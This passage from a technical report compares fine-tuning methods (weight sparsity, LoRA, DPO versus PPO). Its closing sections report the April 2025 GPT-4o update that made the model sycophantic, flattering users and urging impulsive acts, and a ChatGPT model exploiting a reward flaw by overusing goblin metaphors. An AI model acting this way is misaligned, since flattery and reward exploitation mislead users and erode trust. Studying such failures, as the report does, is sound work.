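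*Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) uses the rule that an update changes the stored weight if it is larger than about 1/256 of that weight. For a weight of 0.05, the threshold is about 0.0002. The paper's runs used a learning rate of 0.000003, and AdamW typically moves a weight by about that much per step, so the weight would need about 65 steps in one direction to reach the threshold. The exact number depends on where the weight starts in its rounding interval. From the middle, it needs to move 0.000122, which takes 41 steps, while a weight near the edge may change after one.

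Those small steps can add up because training software usually keeps a second copy of the weights in a 32-bit format. It applies each update to this copy, then rounds the result to 16 bits for the model's calculations. A weight's 32-bit value can therefore change at every step while its 16-bit value stays the same.

In GRPO runs on open models with up to 7 billion weights, Miahi and Belilovsky found that about 99% of the gradients were non-zero at each step, yet about 99% of the 16-bit weights didn't change from one step to the next. *SparseRL-Sync* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured how many values in both copies of a 30-billion-weight model changed between one transfer of weights and the next, in several formats.

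| Format | Values that changed in a GRPO run |
|---|---|
| 32-bit | 99.5% |
| 16-bit, with finer spacing than bfloat16 | 2.4% |
| bfloat16 | 0.6% |
| 8-bit | 0.07% |

This is strong evidence that rounding produces the step-by-step sparsity, because the underlying update was the same in every row. Two other results fit this explanation. Most of the sparsity disappeared when Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate. They also cite Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, who found that storing the weights in 32 bits removed most of the sparsity without improving performance.

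The 99% figure is for a single step, while the 36% to 92% range is for whole runs. Changes often recur in the same weights. If each step changed a different 1%, all of the weights would have changed after 100 steps. Hu and colleagues found that by the tenth transfer, around three quarters of the positions that changed had changed before. Some weights also return to their original value, as about 8% did in the PRIME run.

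Rounding may also explain the experiment with the changed weights. Most of the weights that Mukherjee and colleagues froze had the same 16-bit value at the start and end of the ordinary run. If those values also stayed the same throughout the run, freezing the weights would make no difference to the model's calculations. The result would then show that changes too small to alter a weight's 16-bit value don't matter, which is true almost by definition.

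The unchanged normalization layers make sense too, since their weights are often much larger than the model's other weights. A weight of 0.5 would need to rise by almost 0.002 for the change to register, which would take about 650 steps at a learning rate of 0.000003.

The sparsity of Tülu 3's released weights is still real. The institute distributes the models in bfloat16, so a weight whose stored value is unchanged is exactly the same in the model people download. But this sparsity doesn't show that DPO found a small set of weights responsible for good answers and ignored the rest.

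### Why supervised fine-tuning changes more

Rounding alone can't explain the difference, because SFT goes through the same rounding and still changes most of the weights. Mukherjee and colleagues attribute the difference to the training data, arguing that a model needs less adjustment to learn from answers it might have written itself than to imitate unfamiliar text. They report that SFT on a math model's own correct answers left about 91% of the weights unchanged, while DPO on data unlike the model's previous training left only about 7% unchanged. A KL penalty made little difference. GRPO left 69.8% of the weights unchanged with one and 68.8% without.

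Miahi and Belilovsky think the learning rate is the main factor. Reinforcement learning becomes unstable at high rates (above about 0.000005 in their runs), so developers use lower rates for it than for SFT.

Tülu 3 shows how large this effect could be. Adding up the learning rates over a run gives a rough limit on how far AdamW can move a weight if every step goes in the same direction. The DPO stage of the smaller model took about 2,100 steps, with a learning rate that peaked at 0.0000005 and then declined to zero, for a total of about 0.0005. The SFT stage took about 14,700 steps with a peak ten times as high, for a total of about 0.037, roughly 70 times as much. For a weight of 0.05 to register a change, nearly a quarter of the possible DPO movement would have to remain after steps in opposite directions cancel, compared with less than 1% of the possible SFT movement.

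This calculation doesn't refute the explanation based on data. Unfamiliar text may repeatedly move a weight in the same direction, while updates from answers the model was already likely to give may mostly cancel out. Separating the two explanations would require SFT and DPO runs with the same learning rate and number of steps. In the nearest comparison, Zhu and colleagues examined two models trained separately from the same 14-billion-weight base to similar performance in math. SFT left 18.8% of the weights unchanged and GRPO left 68.3%, but the two runs may have used different learning rates.

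The contrast also has exceptions. Using the fixed tolerance, Wu and colleagues found that 60.4% of one math model's weights were unchanged after SFT, while only 46.5% of another's were unchanged after reinforcement learning. A developer therefore can't tell which method produced a model just by counting changed weights.

Chen and colleagues show that rounding matters for SFT and DPO as well as RLVR. Some developers save memory by applying updates directly to the 16-bit weights, without keeping the more precise copy. Small updates are then lost instead of accumulating. In this setting, halving the learning rate halves the size of each update and roughly halves the number of weights that change, so progress per step falls to about a quarter.

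This changes how to choose a learning rate. Suppose a developer finds the best rate while training only the last of a model's 32 blocks of layers, then wants to train all 32. According to Chen and colleagues, the developer should divide the rate by about 32 with a precise copy, but by only about 5.7 (the square root of 32) without one. They confirmed the pattern in models with 1 to 8 billion weights.

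### Where the changes land

Separate training runs visibly change the same weights more often than they would if rounding hid updates at random. Zhu and colleagues compared five RLVR models that developers had trained from the same starting model with different data and algorithms. For each pair, they divided the number of weights that changed in both models by the number that changed in at least one. In the layer they report, this ratio was between 0.55 and 0.60, compared with 0.37 to 0.47 expected by chance. The changes also formed stripes along the rows or columns of some matrices. Zhu and colleagues therefore call sparsity a surface effect of a deeper tendency that determines where the updates go.

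Their explanation is based on the structure that pre-training leaves in a weight matrix. A matrix amplifies some directions in its input much more than others, and changing the most amplified ones, called principal directions, has a large effect on what the model does. Zhu and colleagues argue that each step of reinforcement learning can change the model's answers only slightly, so its updates avoid the principal directions. In their measurements, RLVR hardly rotated these directions or changed how strongly the matrix amplifies them, while SFT did both much more. They also found little change in a Llama 3 model trained with DPO.

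They tested the idea by restricting which weights they trained in a 1.5-billion-weight model. After 500 training steps, the average scores on four math tests were as follows.

| Weights in training | Share of weights | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 58.6 |
| Outside the principal set, or small | 74% | 58.4 |
| Random selection of the same size | 74% | 56.9 |
| Outside the principal set | 50% | 56.9 |
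| Principal set only | 50% | 55.4 |

The order fits the theory, but the differences are modest. Even the selection expected to work worst scored only about three points below full training.

In another experiment, Zhu and colleagues rearranged the weights of individual layers without changing the model's output. After training, the overlap between the weights that changed and those that changed in an ordinary run fell to chance level in the rearranged layers and stayed high in the others. The location of the changes therefore depends on how the existing weights are arranged. But the experiment doesn't fully separate their theory from the effect of rounding, because some of the rearrangements also altered which weights were small. Rounding hides fewer changes to small weights, and RLVR's visible changes did fall on small weights more often than chance would predict.

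Even when two runs change the same weights, they may move them in different directions. Wu and colleagues found that the updates of separately trained RLVR models were nearly orthogonal, so the direction of one is almost no help in predicting the direction of the other. This affects model merging, in which developers combine models by averaging or adding their weight changes. On GSM8K, merging two SFT models gave higher accuracy than the average of their separate accuracies, but merging two RLVR models gave lower accuracy. The RLVR updates were sparse and left more of the model unchanged, but that wasn't enough to make them merge well.

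### Low-rank adapters

Developers can also limit the changes in advance. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes a weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to it:

W_new = W + BA

A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns has about 16.8 million weights. At rank 8, B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, so together they contain 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% as many. Training only these numbers saves memory because the optimizer keeps running averages only for them. In DPO or PPO, the adapter can also remove the need for a separate copy of the reference model, since switching it off restores the original weights.

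LoRA's change to the weights, the product BA, usually has a non-zero value in every position but a rank of at most 8, whereas full DPO training of Tülu 3 produced sparse changes with nearly full rank. In a report cited by Zhu and colleagues, John Schulman and the company Thinking Machines Lab found that adapters with a rank of 1 could match full training in reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning therefore apparently doesn't always need the high-rank changes that full training produces.

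PiSSA, a variant of LoRA, starts its adapter from the weight matrix's principal directions, which can help in SFT. Zhu and colleagues compared it with ordinary LoRA in RLVR, using three ranks and three learning rates on a 1.5-billion-weight model. PiSSA brought no clear gain, and at higher learning rates its training often collapsed earlier than LoRA's. The runs lasted only 200 steps, but the result supports the view that reinforcement learning works better when its updates lie away from those directions.

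### What DPO changes inside a model

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, studied how DPO changes a model's behavior, which counting weights can't explain. They used GPT-2 medium, a small model from 2019 that often continues text with insults or obscenities. Much of a language model consists of neurons that each respond to a pattern in the model's internal values and, when active, add a fixed vector to those values. The researchers found neurons whose vectors made toxic words more likely. They then ran DPO on about 24,600 pairs of continuations, with the harmless one in each pair marked as chosen and the toxic one as rejected.

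After DPO, the average toxicity score on prompts designed to provoke toxic text fell from 0.453 to 0.208. The toxic vectors had hardly changed, but small changes across many earlier weights had shifted the model's internal values so that the neurons that write these vectors became active less often. To check this, the researchers made seven of these neurons much more sensitive to their input, and toxicity rose to 0.458, about where it had been before DPO. The training had bypassed the model's ability to write toxic text without removing it, which may help explain why people can sometimes undo safety training so easily.

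Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2025) later found this account incomplete in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, which examined GPT-2 medium and three newer models with 2 to 8 billion weights. Reduced activity in toxic neurons explained only 2.5% to 24% of DPO's effect, depending on the model. The rest came from small shifts in activity across a very large number of neurons, some of which reduced toxicity while others promoted harmless text.

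This fits the evidence from Tülu 3 that DPO's changes are small and spread across nearly every matrix. But toxicity is a narrow target, and an automatic scorer can recognize much of it from individual words. DPO may work differently when, as in Tülu 3, it teaches a model to give clearer explanations or better solutions to math problems.

### RLHF and RFT remain unmeasured

The strongest evidence on DPO comes from the weight count for Tülu 3 and the toxicity studies. The rounding measurements by Miahi and Belilovsky and by Hu and colleagues come from GRPO and similar reinforcement learning methods, and the work on merging covers RLVR. Zhu and colleagues studied mostly RLVR models and checked only some of their findings on DPO.

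No result here covers RLHF as InstructGPT did it, using PPO and a reward model trained on human comparisons. This gap is easy to miss because some papers use the term RLHF for other methods. Miahi and Belilovsky credit Mukherjee and colleagues with finding sparsity in "PPO-based RLHF", but the PPO model in that study learned math from automatically generated rewards. Zhu and colleagues use the term for models trained with DPO and SimPO. PPO on human preferences also tends to use a low learning rate and train on the model's own answers, so it would probably leave many bfloat16 weights unchanged, but someone would need to measure this.

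None of these studies measured the RLVR stage of Tülu 3 either, although the institute has released the weights from before and after it. Such a comparison isn't possible for OpenAI's RFT because the weights are closed, and OpenAI hasn't said whether it trained the full model or a small adapter.

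## PPO and DPO trained on the same preference data

*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared PPO with DPO on Tülu 2, the predecessor of Tülu 3. The researchers, from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, trained the 13-billion-weight version with each method on the same preference pairs. For PPO, they trained the reward model on those pairs, and the policy generated new answers to the same prompts, so both methods relied on the same judgments.

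The scores below average the results on factual knowledge, reasoning, coding, truthfulness, safety and instruction following. Before preference training, the model scored 56.8.

| Preference data | Source of the judgments | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | Votes on web posts | 56.7 | 57.3 |
| Chatbot Arena (2023) | Volunteers comparing chatbots | 54.7 | 55.9 |
| HH-RLHF | Human annotators | 57.8 | 57.9 |
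| Nectar | A language model | 58.4 | 58.7 |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 61.0 | 62.2 |

PPO did better than DPO on every dataset, by 0.7 points on average, and Ivison and colleagues report the difference as statistically significant. But the difference may not be much larger than the variation between runs. The paper gives two scores, 62.2 and 61.7, for what it describes as the same PPO setup on UltraFeedback.

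Which method leads also depends on the skill. In coding, PPO was ahead on all five datasets, by an average of 2.9 points. Its average lead of 2.3 points in safety comes entirely from Chatbot Arena, where DPO's safety score fell to 67.3 and PPO's to 79.4. On each of the other four datasets, the two methods scored within a point of each other in safety. In truthfulness, DPO led by an average of 2.5 points, though it did not lead on UltraFeedback.

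The PPO models were far more likely than the DPO models to write out their reasoning on math problems, and Ivison and colleagues think this may explain why they scored better on reasoning. On-policy training could produce this behavior even if few answers in the dataset included written reasoning, because the reward model scores whatever the policy writes.

### The choice of data mattered more

Switching datasets changed the scores much more than switching methods did. Training on UltraFeedback instead of the same number of StackExchange pairs raised the average by 4.3 points with DPO and 4.9 with PPO. Ivison and colleagues also ran DPO on 14 datasets of different sizes. The results ranged from 51.5 to 61.0, and three of the datasets made the model worse.

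The best results came from data in which the judge had rated each answer separately on several qualities, such as helpfulness and honesty. In UltraFeedback, averaging those ratings gave a score of 61.0, while using GPT-4's single overall rating gave 60.3. Training on 9,270 pairs from HelpSteer, which also has separate ratings, worked about as well as training on 158,530 pairs from HH-RLHF.

The quality of the answers seemed to matter less. Using 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts, the researchers got scores of 57.3 with answers from only strong models, 58.1 with only middling models and 57.5 with only weak models. A developer with a limited budget should therefore probably spend it on better judgments before paying for PPO.

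PPO gives the developer more parts to improve. Replacing the 13-billion-parameter reward model with one of 70 billion raised the policy's average score from 62.2 to 62.8, mostly because accuracy on GSM8K rose from 53% to 58%. But a better reward model didn't always produce a better policy. Training the smaller reward model on more varied data raised its score on RewardBench, a test of reward models, from 61.0 to 79.8, yet the policy's average fell to 61.6.

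PPO can also train on prompts for which nobody has compared answers. When it used a 70-billion-parameter reward model and prompts from GSM8K's training set, accuracy on the GSM8K test rose from 46% to 62%. DPO would have needed pairs of answers to those prompts, with a preference marked for each pair. However, adding math and coding prompts to the general mix didn't improve the overall average.

A smaller experiment with Llama 3 8B gave a similar ranking. DPO scored 64.1, while PPO scored 64.9 with a reward model of the same size and 65.8 with the larger one. PPO scored higher with both reward models, although one sentence in the paper says that DPO did better on Llama 3.

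### Dialogue and safety

Two months earlier, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, had found a larger gap. They trained Llama 2 7B on HH-RLHF, the dataset for which Rafailov and colleagues had lacked a working PPO baseline. On a separate reward model not used in training, PPO's answers scored an average of 0.718, DPO's 0.611, and the supervised fine-tuned model's 0.532. With GPT-4 as the judge, PPO's answer won 42% of direct comparisons and DPO's won 30%, and the rest were ties.

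Ivison and colleagues found a lead of only 0.1 points on the same dataset. Much of the difference is probably due to the tests used. Xu and colleagues judged replies to the kind of conversation the models had trained on, whereas Ivison and colleagues averaged scores across tests that included factual knowledge and coding, which conversational data hardly improves.

PPO and DPO differed most on safety. Xu and colleagues used SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate labels for helpfulness and safety. If both answers in a pair were safe, they marked the more helpful one as chosen. Otherwise, they marked the safer one. The starting model gave safe answers 41.6% of the time. DPO raised this to 55.4% and PPO to 99.5%.

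DPO's safety rate rose a lot when the researchers changed the starting model and the preference data. Supervised fine-tuning on the dataset's safe answers before DPO raised the rate to 71.8%, and removing pairs with two unsafe answers raised it to 80.8%. Such pairs train a model to make one unsafe answer more likely than another. Also removing pairs with two safe answers raised the rate to 95.8%, but the model became much less helpful, presumably because it could no longer learn from those pairs which safe answers were useful. PPO reached its safety rate without this filtering.

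### An answer missing from the data

PPO and DPO start from the same objective, so it isn't obvious why they should produce such different models. One reason is that DPO can favor answers nobody has judged. The earlier example of this, with three possible answers, comes from Xu and colleagues. The reference model never gives the third answer, and the data compares only the first two. If a is the policy's probability for the chosen answer and b is its probability for the rejected one, the DPO loss is

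L = log( 1 + (b / a)^β )

The third answer's probability doesn't appear in the formula. The table shows two policies that make the chosen answer 100 times as likely as the rejected one, and they have the same loss at β = 0.1.

| Policy | Chosen | Rejected | Never judged | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Mostly the chosen answer | 0.900 | 0.009 | 0.091 | 0.49 |
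| Mostly the unjudged answer | 0.100 | 0.001 | 0.899 | 0.49 |

The loss approaches zero as b does, even if the policy gives the unjudged answer 90% of the time. RLHF rules out such a policy because the KL divergence is infinite for any policy that gives an answer the reference model never gives, and no reward could make up for that. If the reward model fits the single comparison perfectly, the best policy always gives the chosen answer.

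This separation depends on the reference model giving an answer zero probability, and real language models give every answer some probability. Suppose the reference probabilities are 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02, and the reward model scores the first two answers 1 and 0. If it scores the third 0.5, the best RLHF policy at β = 0.1 gives that answer less than 0.1% of the time. If it wrongly scores the third 1.5, the share rises to 86%. RLHF is therefore safe here only if the reward model gives a reasonable score to an answer nobody judged. With DPO, the third answer's probability depends on how training on the other two changes the weights that all three share.

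Xu and colleagues also tested the idea with small neural networks, using eight prompts and eight possible answers. DPO raised the probability of one unjudged answer from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also gave some unjudged answers too high a reward, but the KL penalty kept PPO from favoring them, and PPO found the best policy.

Raheja and Pochhi use a more general result by Song and colleagues to explain why PPO does better when preference data lacks diversity. To guarantee the best policy, DPO needs data that covers the answers any policy might give, whereas online reinforcement learning needs data that covers only the best policy's answers. This can't fully explain PPO's lead, because UltraFeedback's prompts are diverse and the lead there was as large as on any other dataset.

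Song and colleagues also propose a remedy called hybrid preference optimization, which keeps the DPO loss on the fixed pairs and adds a KL penalty computed on new answers from the current policy. In the three-answer example, this penalty would rule out the unjudged answer. The method requires generating text during training, but nobody has to judge that text.

### When a model is too limited

Better coverage wouldn't remove every difference between PPO and DPO. In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2026) assume unlimited comparisons and perfect optimization, and examine what happens when the reward model can't represent the true rewards or the policy model can't represent the optimal policy. They score both methods on their shared objective, calculated with the true rewards.

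A calculation with three answers illustrates their main cases. Suppose A, B and C have true rewards of 0, 5 and −1, the reference model gives each a third of the time, and β = 1. People then prefer B to A 99% of the time and C to A 27% of the time. A model too limited to tell B from C has to treat them alike. The reference model scores 1.33 on the objective, and the trained models score as follows.

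| Which model can't tell B from C | RLHF | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 3.91 | 3.91 |
| The policy | 1.66 | 1.52 |
| The reward model | 1.52 | 3.91 |
| Both | 1.52 | 1.52 |

When only the policy is limited, RLHF still has the correct rewards. B and C are worth 2 on average, so RLHF raises their combined probability to 94%. DPO has to fit the preference rates with one number for both answers. The average of 99% and 27% is 63%, which corresponds to a reward of 0.54, so DPO raises their combined probability to only 77%. It undervalues B because a preference rate can't exceed 100%, however much better B is.

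When only the reward model is limited, it makes that same mistake and scores both B and C 0.54. The policy could separate them, but it gets no extra reward for choosing B. DPO doesn't use the reward model, so its policy gives B 99% of the time.

Shi and colleagues prove that RLHF does at least as well as DPO when only the policy is limited, and that DPO does at least as well as RLHF when only the reward model is limited. If both are limited in exactly the same way, the two methods perform equally well. If one is more limited than the other, either method can do better, depending on the task.

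To test the theory, Shi and colleagues used GPT-2 large, which has 774 million weights, and treated an existing harmlessness scorer as the true reward. They limited the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and the reward model by training only its last block and output layer. They then compared RLHF with online DPO, which trains on pairs of new answers. RLHF did better when only the policy was limited, and DPO did better when only the reward model was. When both were limited, RLHF did worse, which they attribute to the reward model being weaker than the policy.

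The results match the predictions, but the models were small and the researchers chose the models' limits to fit the theory. In the runs with a strong reward model, RLHF used the true scorer, so it avoided the errors that come from learning a reward from comparisons.

Shi and colleagues interpret several earlier experiments as support for their argument. For instance, they suggest that DPO beat PPO in the 2023 film-review task because PPO's reward model was weak. But DPO also beat the version of PPO that received the true scores, which a weak reward model can't explain.

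### Why a reward model can help

An advantage for RLHF over DPO is still puzzling, because the reward model learns from the same preference pairs that DPO uses. Shi and colleagues, citing Swamy and colleagues, note that learning a reward first can lose information from those pairs but can't add any. If the extra step helps, it must be because the reward model's task is easier to learn than the policy's.

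A reward model only has to score finished answers, but a policy writes one token at a time, so it also has to learn which openings tend to lead to good answers. Suppose a good answer has a reward of 2, a bad one has a reward of 0, and β = 1. The reference model produces a good answer half the time after one opening and a tenth of the time after another. For the best policy, the first opening has a value of log(0.5 × e² + 0.5), or 1.43, and the second has a value of 0.49. These values depend on the reference model as well as the reward, so they can be complicated even when the reward is simple.

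Shi and colleagues prove that DPO can need more data as a result. They consider two-token answers in which the reward for the first token depends on only k of d features. With n comparisons, the reward model's error can shrink in proportion to k log(d) / n, while DPO's shrinks in proportion to d / n. If 10 of 1,000 features matter, these rates are about 69 / n and 1,000 / n, ignoring constants.

The proof needs a reward-learning method that searches for the best small set of features, which is impractical when there are many features. Shi and colleagues also analyze a practical method, but its error bound shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n, which is too weak to show an advantage in the range where their lower bound for DPO applies. The theorem is better evidence that such a gap can exist than that ordinary reward models benefit from it.

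Shi and colleagues trained GPT-2 large on 1,000 to 9,000 SafeRLHF preference pairs, either as a reward model or with DPO. When data was scarce, the reward model learned the preferences better, both for overall quality and for safety. Shi and colleagues also cite larger experiments by Razin and others, using Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, in which DPO learned the reward less well than a separate reward model did.

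This may explain why a reward model with 6 billion weights was enough to train InstructGPT's policy, which had 175 billion. But this doesn't mean RLHF will always produce a better policy, since PPO still has to turn the rewards into good behavior. In the experiments by Ivison and colleagues, large improvements in the reward model often had little effect on the policy.

### Running DPO on fresh answers

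Developers can give DPO some of PPO's advantages by running it in repeated rounds. In the version that Xu and colleagues tested, the current model writes new answers, a reward model picks the better ones, and DPO trains on the resulting pairs. The trained model then becomes the reference model for the next round. This method needs the reward model that DPO was meant to avoid, but it doesn't need a value model or PPO's token-by-token updates.

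On HH-RLHF, ordinary DPO scored 0.611, iterative DPO 0.678 and PPO 0.718, so iterative DPO closed about 63% of the gap between ordinary DPO and PPO. The improvement appears smaller in direct comparisons judged by GPT-4, where PPO's lead fell from 12 percentage points over ordinary DPO to 8 over iterative DPO.

On SafeRLHF, iterative DPO with fresh answers reached a safety rate of 86.7% after one round and 99.7% after two, about the same as PPO's. Its helpfulness remained far below PPO's. On a scale where the dataset creators' own model scores 0, iterative DPO scored −2.96 after four rounds. PPO scored 1.69, or 4.47 when it also started from the model trained on safe answers.

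In theory, whether fresh answers help DPO depends on the limits of the policy and the reward model. In the three-answer case where only the policy is limited, B and C stay equally likely, so A is still compared with B as often as with C, and DPO reaches the same result from fresh pairs as from old ones. Shi and colleagues prove that even a sampling scheme designed to bring online DPO closer to RLHF can fail to close this gap. But when the policy and the reward model have the same limits, online DPO can beat both RLHF and ordinary DPO, because the fresh pairs concentrate the policy's limited capacity on answers it might currently give.

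Shi and colleagues show that online DPO's loss can approximate the RLHF objective, but with an error that may grow as the range of rewards increases. When they multiplied the rewards in their GPT-2 experiment by 4, RLHF had a clear advantage.

### Test scores against preference pairs

Xu and colleagues also compared the methods on programming problems, where a program can check the answers. In PPO, the model received a reward of 10 if its code passed every test and 0 otherwise, as in RLVR or in RFT with a Python grader. For iterative DPO, the model wrote five programs for each problem, and the researchers used the same tests to determine which were correct. If none passed, they used a correct solution from the dataset as the chosen answer.

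The table shows the share of introductory problems in APPS, a collection of programming tasks, that Code Llama models solved within five attempts.

| Model size | After SFT | After iterative DPO | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion weights | 30.0% | 20.9% | 29.4% |
| 13 billion weights | 33.7% | 33.0% | 36.4% |
| 34 billion weights | 38.6% | 34.2% | 44.4% |

Iterative DPO made every model worse, while PPO improved the two larger ones. On CodeContests, a harder set of problems, the largest model solved 15.2% before this training, 22.4% after PPO and 3.2% after iterative DPO. After ordinary DPO on the dataset's correct and incorrect programs, the model solved none of the problems and often wrote meaningless code.

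The collapse looks like a severe case of likelihood displacement, which is especially risky in tasks like math and programming, where few answers are correct. This is a guess, because Xu and colleagues didn't measure which responses gained probability.

PPO needed careful tuning to get these results. With the initial settings, it reduced the largest model's score on introductory problems from 38.6% to 18.0%, well below iterative DPO. Rescaling the advantages within each batch brought the score back to 38.1%. Larger batches raised it to 42.3%, and letting the reference model slowly follow the policy raised it to 44.4%. In dialogue, all three changes together raised the reward only from 0.706 to 0.718. Badly tuned PPO could therefore have scored below DPO on code and still above it in dialogue.

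These experiments are relevant to choosing between RFT and DPO only for tasks with a nearly perfect grader. A language model that scores explanations or tone makes mistakes, and reinforcement learning may teach the model being trained to exploit them. A fair test on explanations or tone would use the same written rubric to score new answers for reinforcement learning and to choose preference pairs for DPO. People who hadn't seen the rubric would then judge the results.

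### Time and memory

Ivison and colleagues reported training times for their 13-billion-weight models on clusters of Google's TPUv3 chips. DPO took 9 hours for three passes over about 61,000 pairs. PPO took three days for one pass over the same prompts, after roughly 10 hours of training for the reward model. Including the reward model, PPO took about nine times as long as DPO. It could have used up to about 18 times as much computation, because they used clusters of two sizes and didn't specify which one ran DPO.

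PPO spent more than 95% of its time generating answers. The researchers tried to speed this up by having the policy generate more answers at once, so some were slightly out of date by the time the policy trained on them.

| Prompts per batch | Answers per prompt | Training time | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1 | 60 hours | 61.7 |
| 256 | 4 | 32 hours | 61.4 |
| 512 | 2 | 16 hours | 61.1 |
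| 512 | 1 | 12 hours | 61.1 |

The fastest version took a fifth of the time but scored almost the same as DPO, which got 61.0 on the same data. If these small differences are real, PPO's advantage in this experiment depended on training on completely fresh answers, which also made it slow.

With 13 billion weights per model and two bytes per weight, PPO's four models would need 104 gigabytes of memory and DPO's two would need 52, not counting gradients and the optimizer's data. Because DPO's dataset is fixed, a developer can also compute the reference model's probabilities once, before training, and then keep only the policy in memory. PPO can't do this because the policy generates the answers during training.

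## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: when the training signal departs from what people want

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning its answers were aimed at pleasing users at the expense of honesty or usefulness. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), as well as flattering people, it validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

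| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| April 24–25 | OpenAI rolls out the update |
| April 27 | OpenAI concludes that the model is misbehaving and changes its standing instructions late that night |
| April 28 | OpenAI starts restoring the previous version, which takes about 24 hours |
| April 29 | OpenAI publishes a short first account |
| May 2 | OpenAI publishes a longer second account |

OpenAI trains ChatGPT's models with supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning, using several reward signals with different weights. These signals measure whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow OpenAI's written principles, and whether users like them. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and added fresher data.

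In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, published on April 29, OpenAI attributed the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. It gave a more specific explanation on May 2. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose the main signal scores a candid answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.6, while the thumbs signal scores them 0.5 and 0.9. If the main signal has 70% of the weight, the candid answer wins by 0.85 to 0.69. If a change reduces that weight to 55%, the candid answer still wins, by 0.78 to 0.74. A second change of the same size reduces it to 40%, and the flattering answer wins by 0.78 to 0.70, even though either change would have passed a test on its own.

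### What the tests missed

Before the release, the model generally did well on OpenAI's fixed sets of test questions. OpenAI also gave the new model to a small number of users in an A/B test, and they seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behavior "felt" slightly off, and none of the release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the positive response from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

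The A/B test was a weak check on this problem. OpenAI says such tests measure things such as thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. A model trained to earn thumbs-up ratings should do well on a test that counts them, whether or not its answers are good for the user.

OpenAI knew from its own records what it had released, which signal it had added and what the tests had shown, but it was less sure why the model had become more sycophantic. It called its explanation an early assessment and said that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect. Neither account mentions retraining the model without the thumbs signal, which would have tested the explanation directly, or gives the rate of sycophantic answers before and after the update.

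Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing and let behavior problems block a launch even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to try some updates on volunteers first. In its April 29 account, OpenAI promised to weight long-term satisfaction more heavily and to let users choose from several default personalities.

### Why more training can make answers worse

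The thumbs signal is a proxy, a score that stands in for a quality that is harder to measure. Training on a proxy often improves the real quality at first, then damages it while the proxy score keeps rising. Researchers call this over-optimization, which *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines as the range in which a higher proxy reward means a lower true reward.

The standard experiment is by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Measuring the effect precisely with human judgments was too expensive, so the researchers used InstructGPT's 6-billion-weight reward model in place of people and treated its scores as the true, or "gold", reward. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion weights, on 90,000 of the pairs. Finally, they used PPO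 to train a policy against each proxy and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

The gold reward rose and then fell. It fitted the formula

R(d) = d (a − b log d), where d = √(KL divergence from the starting policy)

The constants a and b depend on the proxy reward model. The table uses made-up values, a = 1 and b = 0.4, and assumes that the proxy score is proportional to d, which was roughly true later in training.

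| KL divergence | Proxy score | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| 20 | 4.5 | 1.8 |
| 50 | 7.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 0.8 |
| 148 | 12.2 | 0.0 |

At a divergence of 148, all of the real gain is gone, but a developer who saw only the proxy score would think the model was still improving. With this formula, the gold reward always returns to its starting level at about 7.4 times the divergence at which it peaks.

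Simple random error can't explain the fall. Suppose the proxy is the gold reward plus independent noise, and the gold reward and the noise follow normal distributions with the same spread. Answers with a proxy score 2 points above average then have a gold reward 1 point above average, on average, so a higher proxy score still predicts a better answer. For quality to fall, the proxy must be systematically wrong. It may give high scores to answers unlike any in its training data, or it may have learned to reward something that tends to accompany good answers, such as length.

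Larger proxy models and more comparisons both helped. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies barely did better than chance. Larger policies gained less from training but didn't over-optimize more.

In this experiment the gold model's scores are correct by definition, so the proxy can be wrong only by failing to predict them. The GPT-4o update probably had a different problem. The users who pressed thumbs-up may have liked the flattering answers, in which case a reward model that predicted their ratings perfectly would still have rewarded flattery.

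### Goblins in ChatGPT

A later OpenAI model exploited a more trivial flaw in its reward. Starting with GPT-5.1, ChatGPT mentioned goblins, gremlins and similar creatures unusually often. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that mentions of "goblin" rose by 175% after that model's launch. OpenAI traced the habit to the training of a personality option called "Nerdy", for which a reward signal had accidentally favored metaphors about creatures.

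The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, so a Nerdy response contained on average about 78 times as many goblin mentions as other responses did. The remaining third came from responses without that personality, because a feedback loop in training had spread them.

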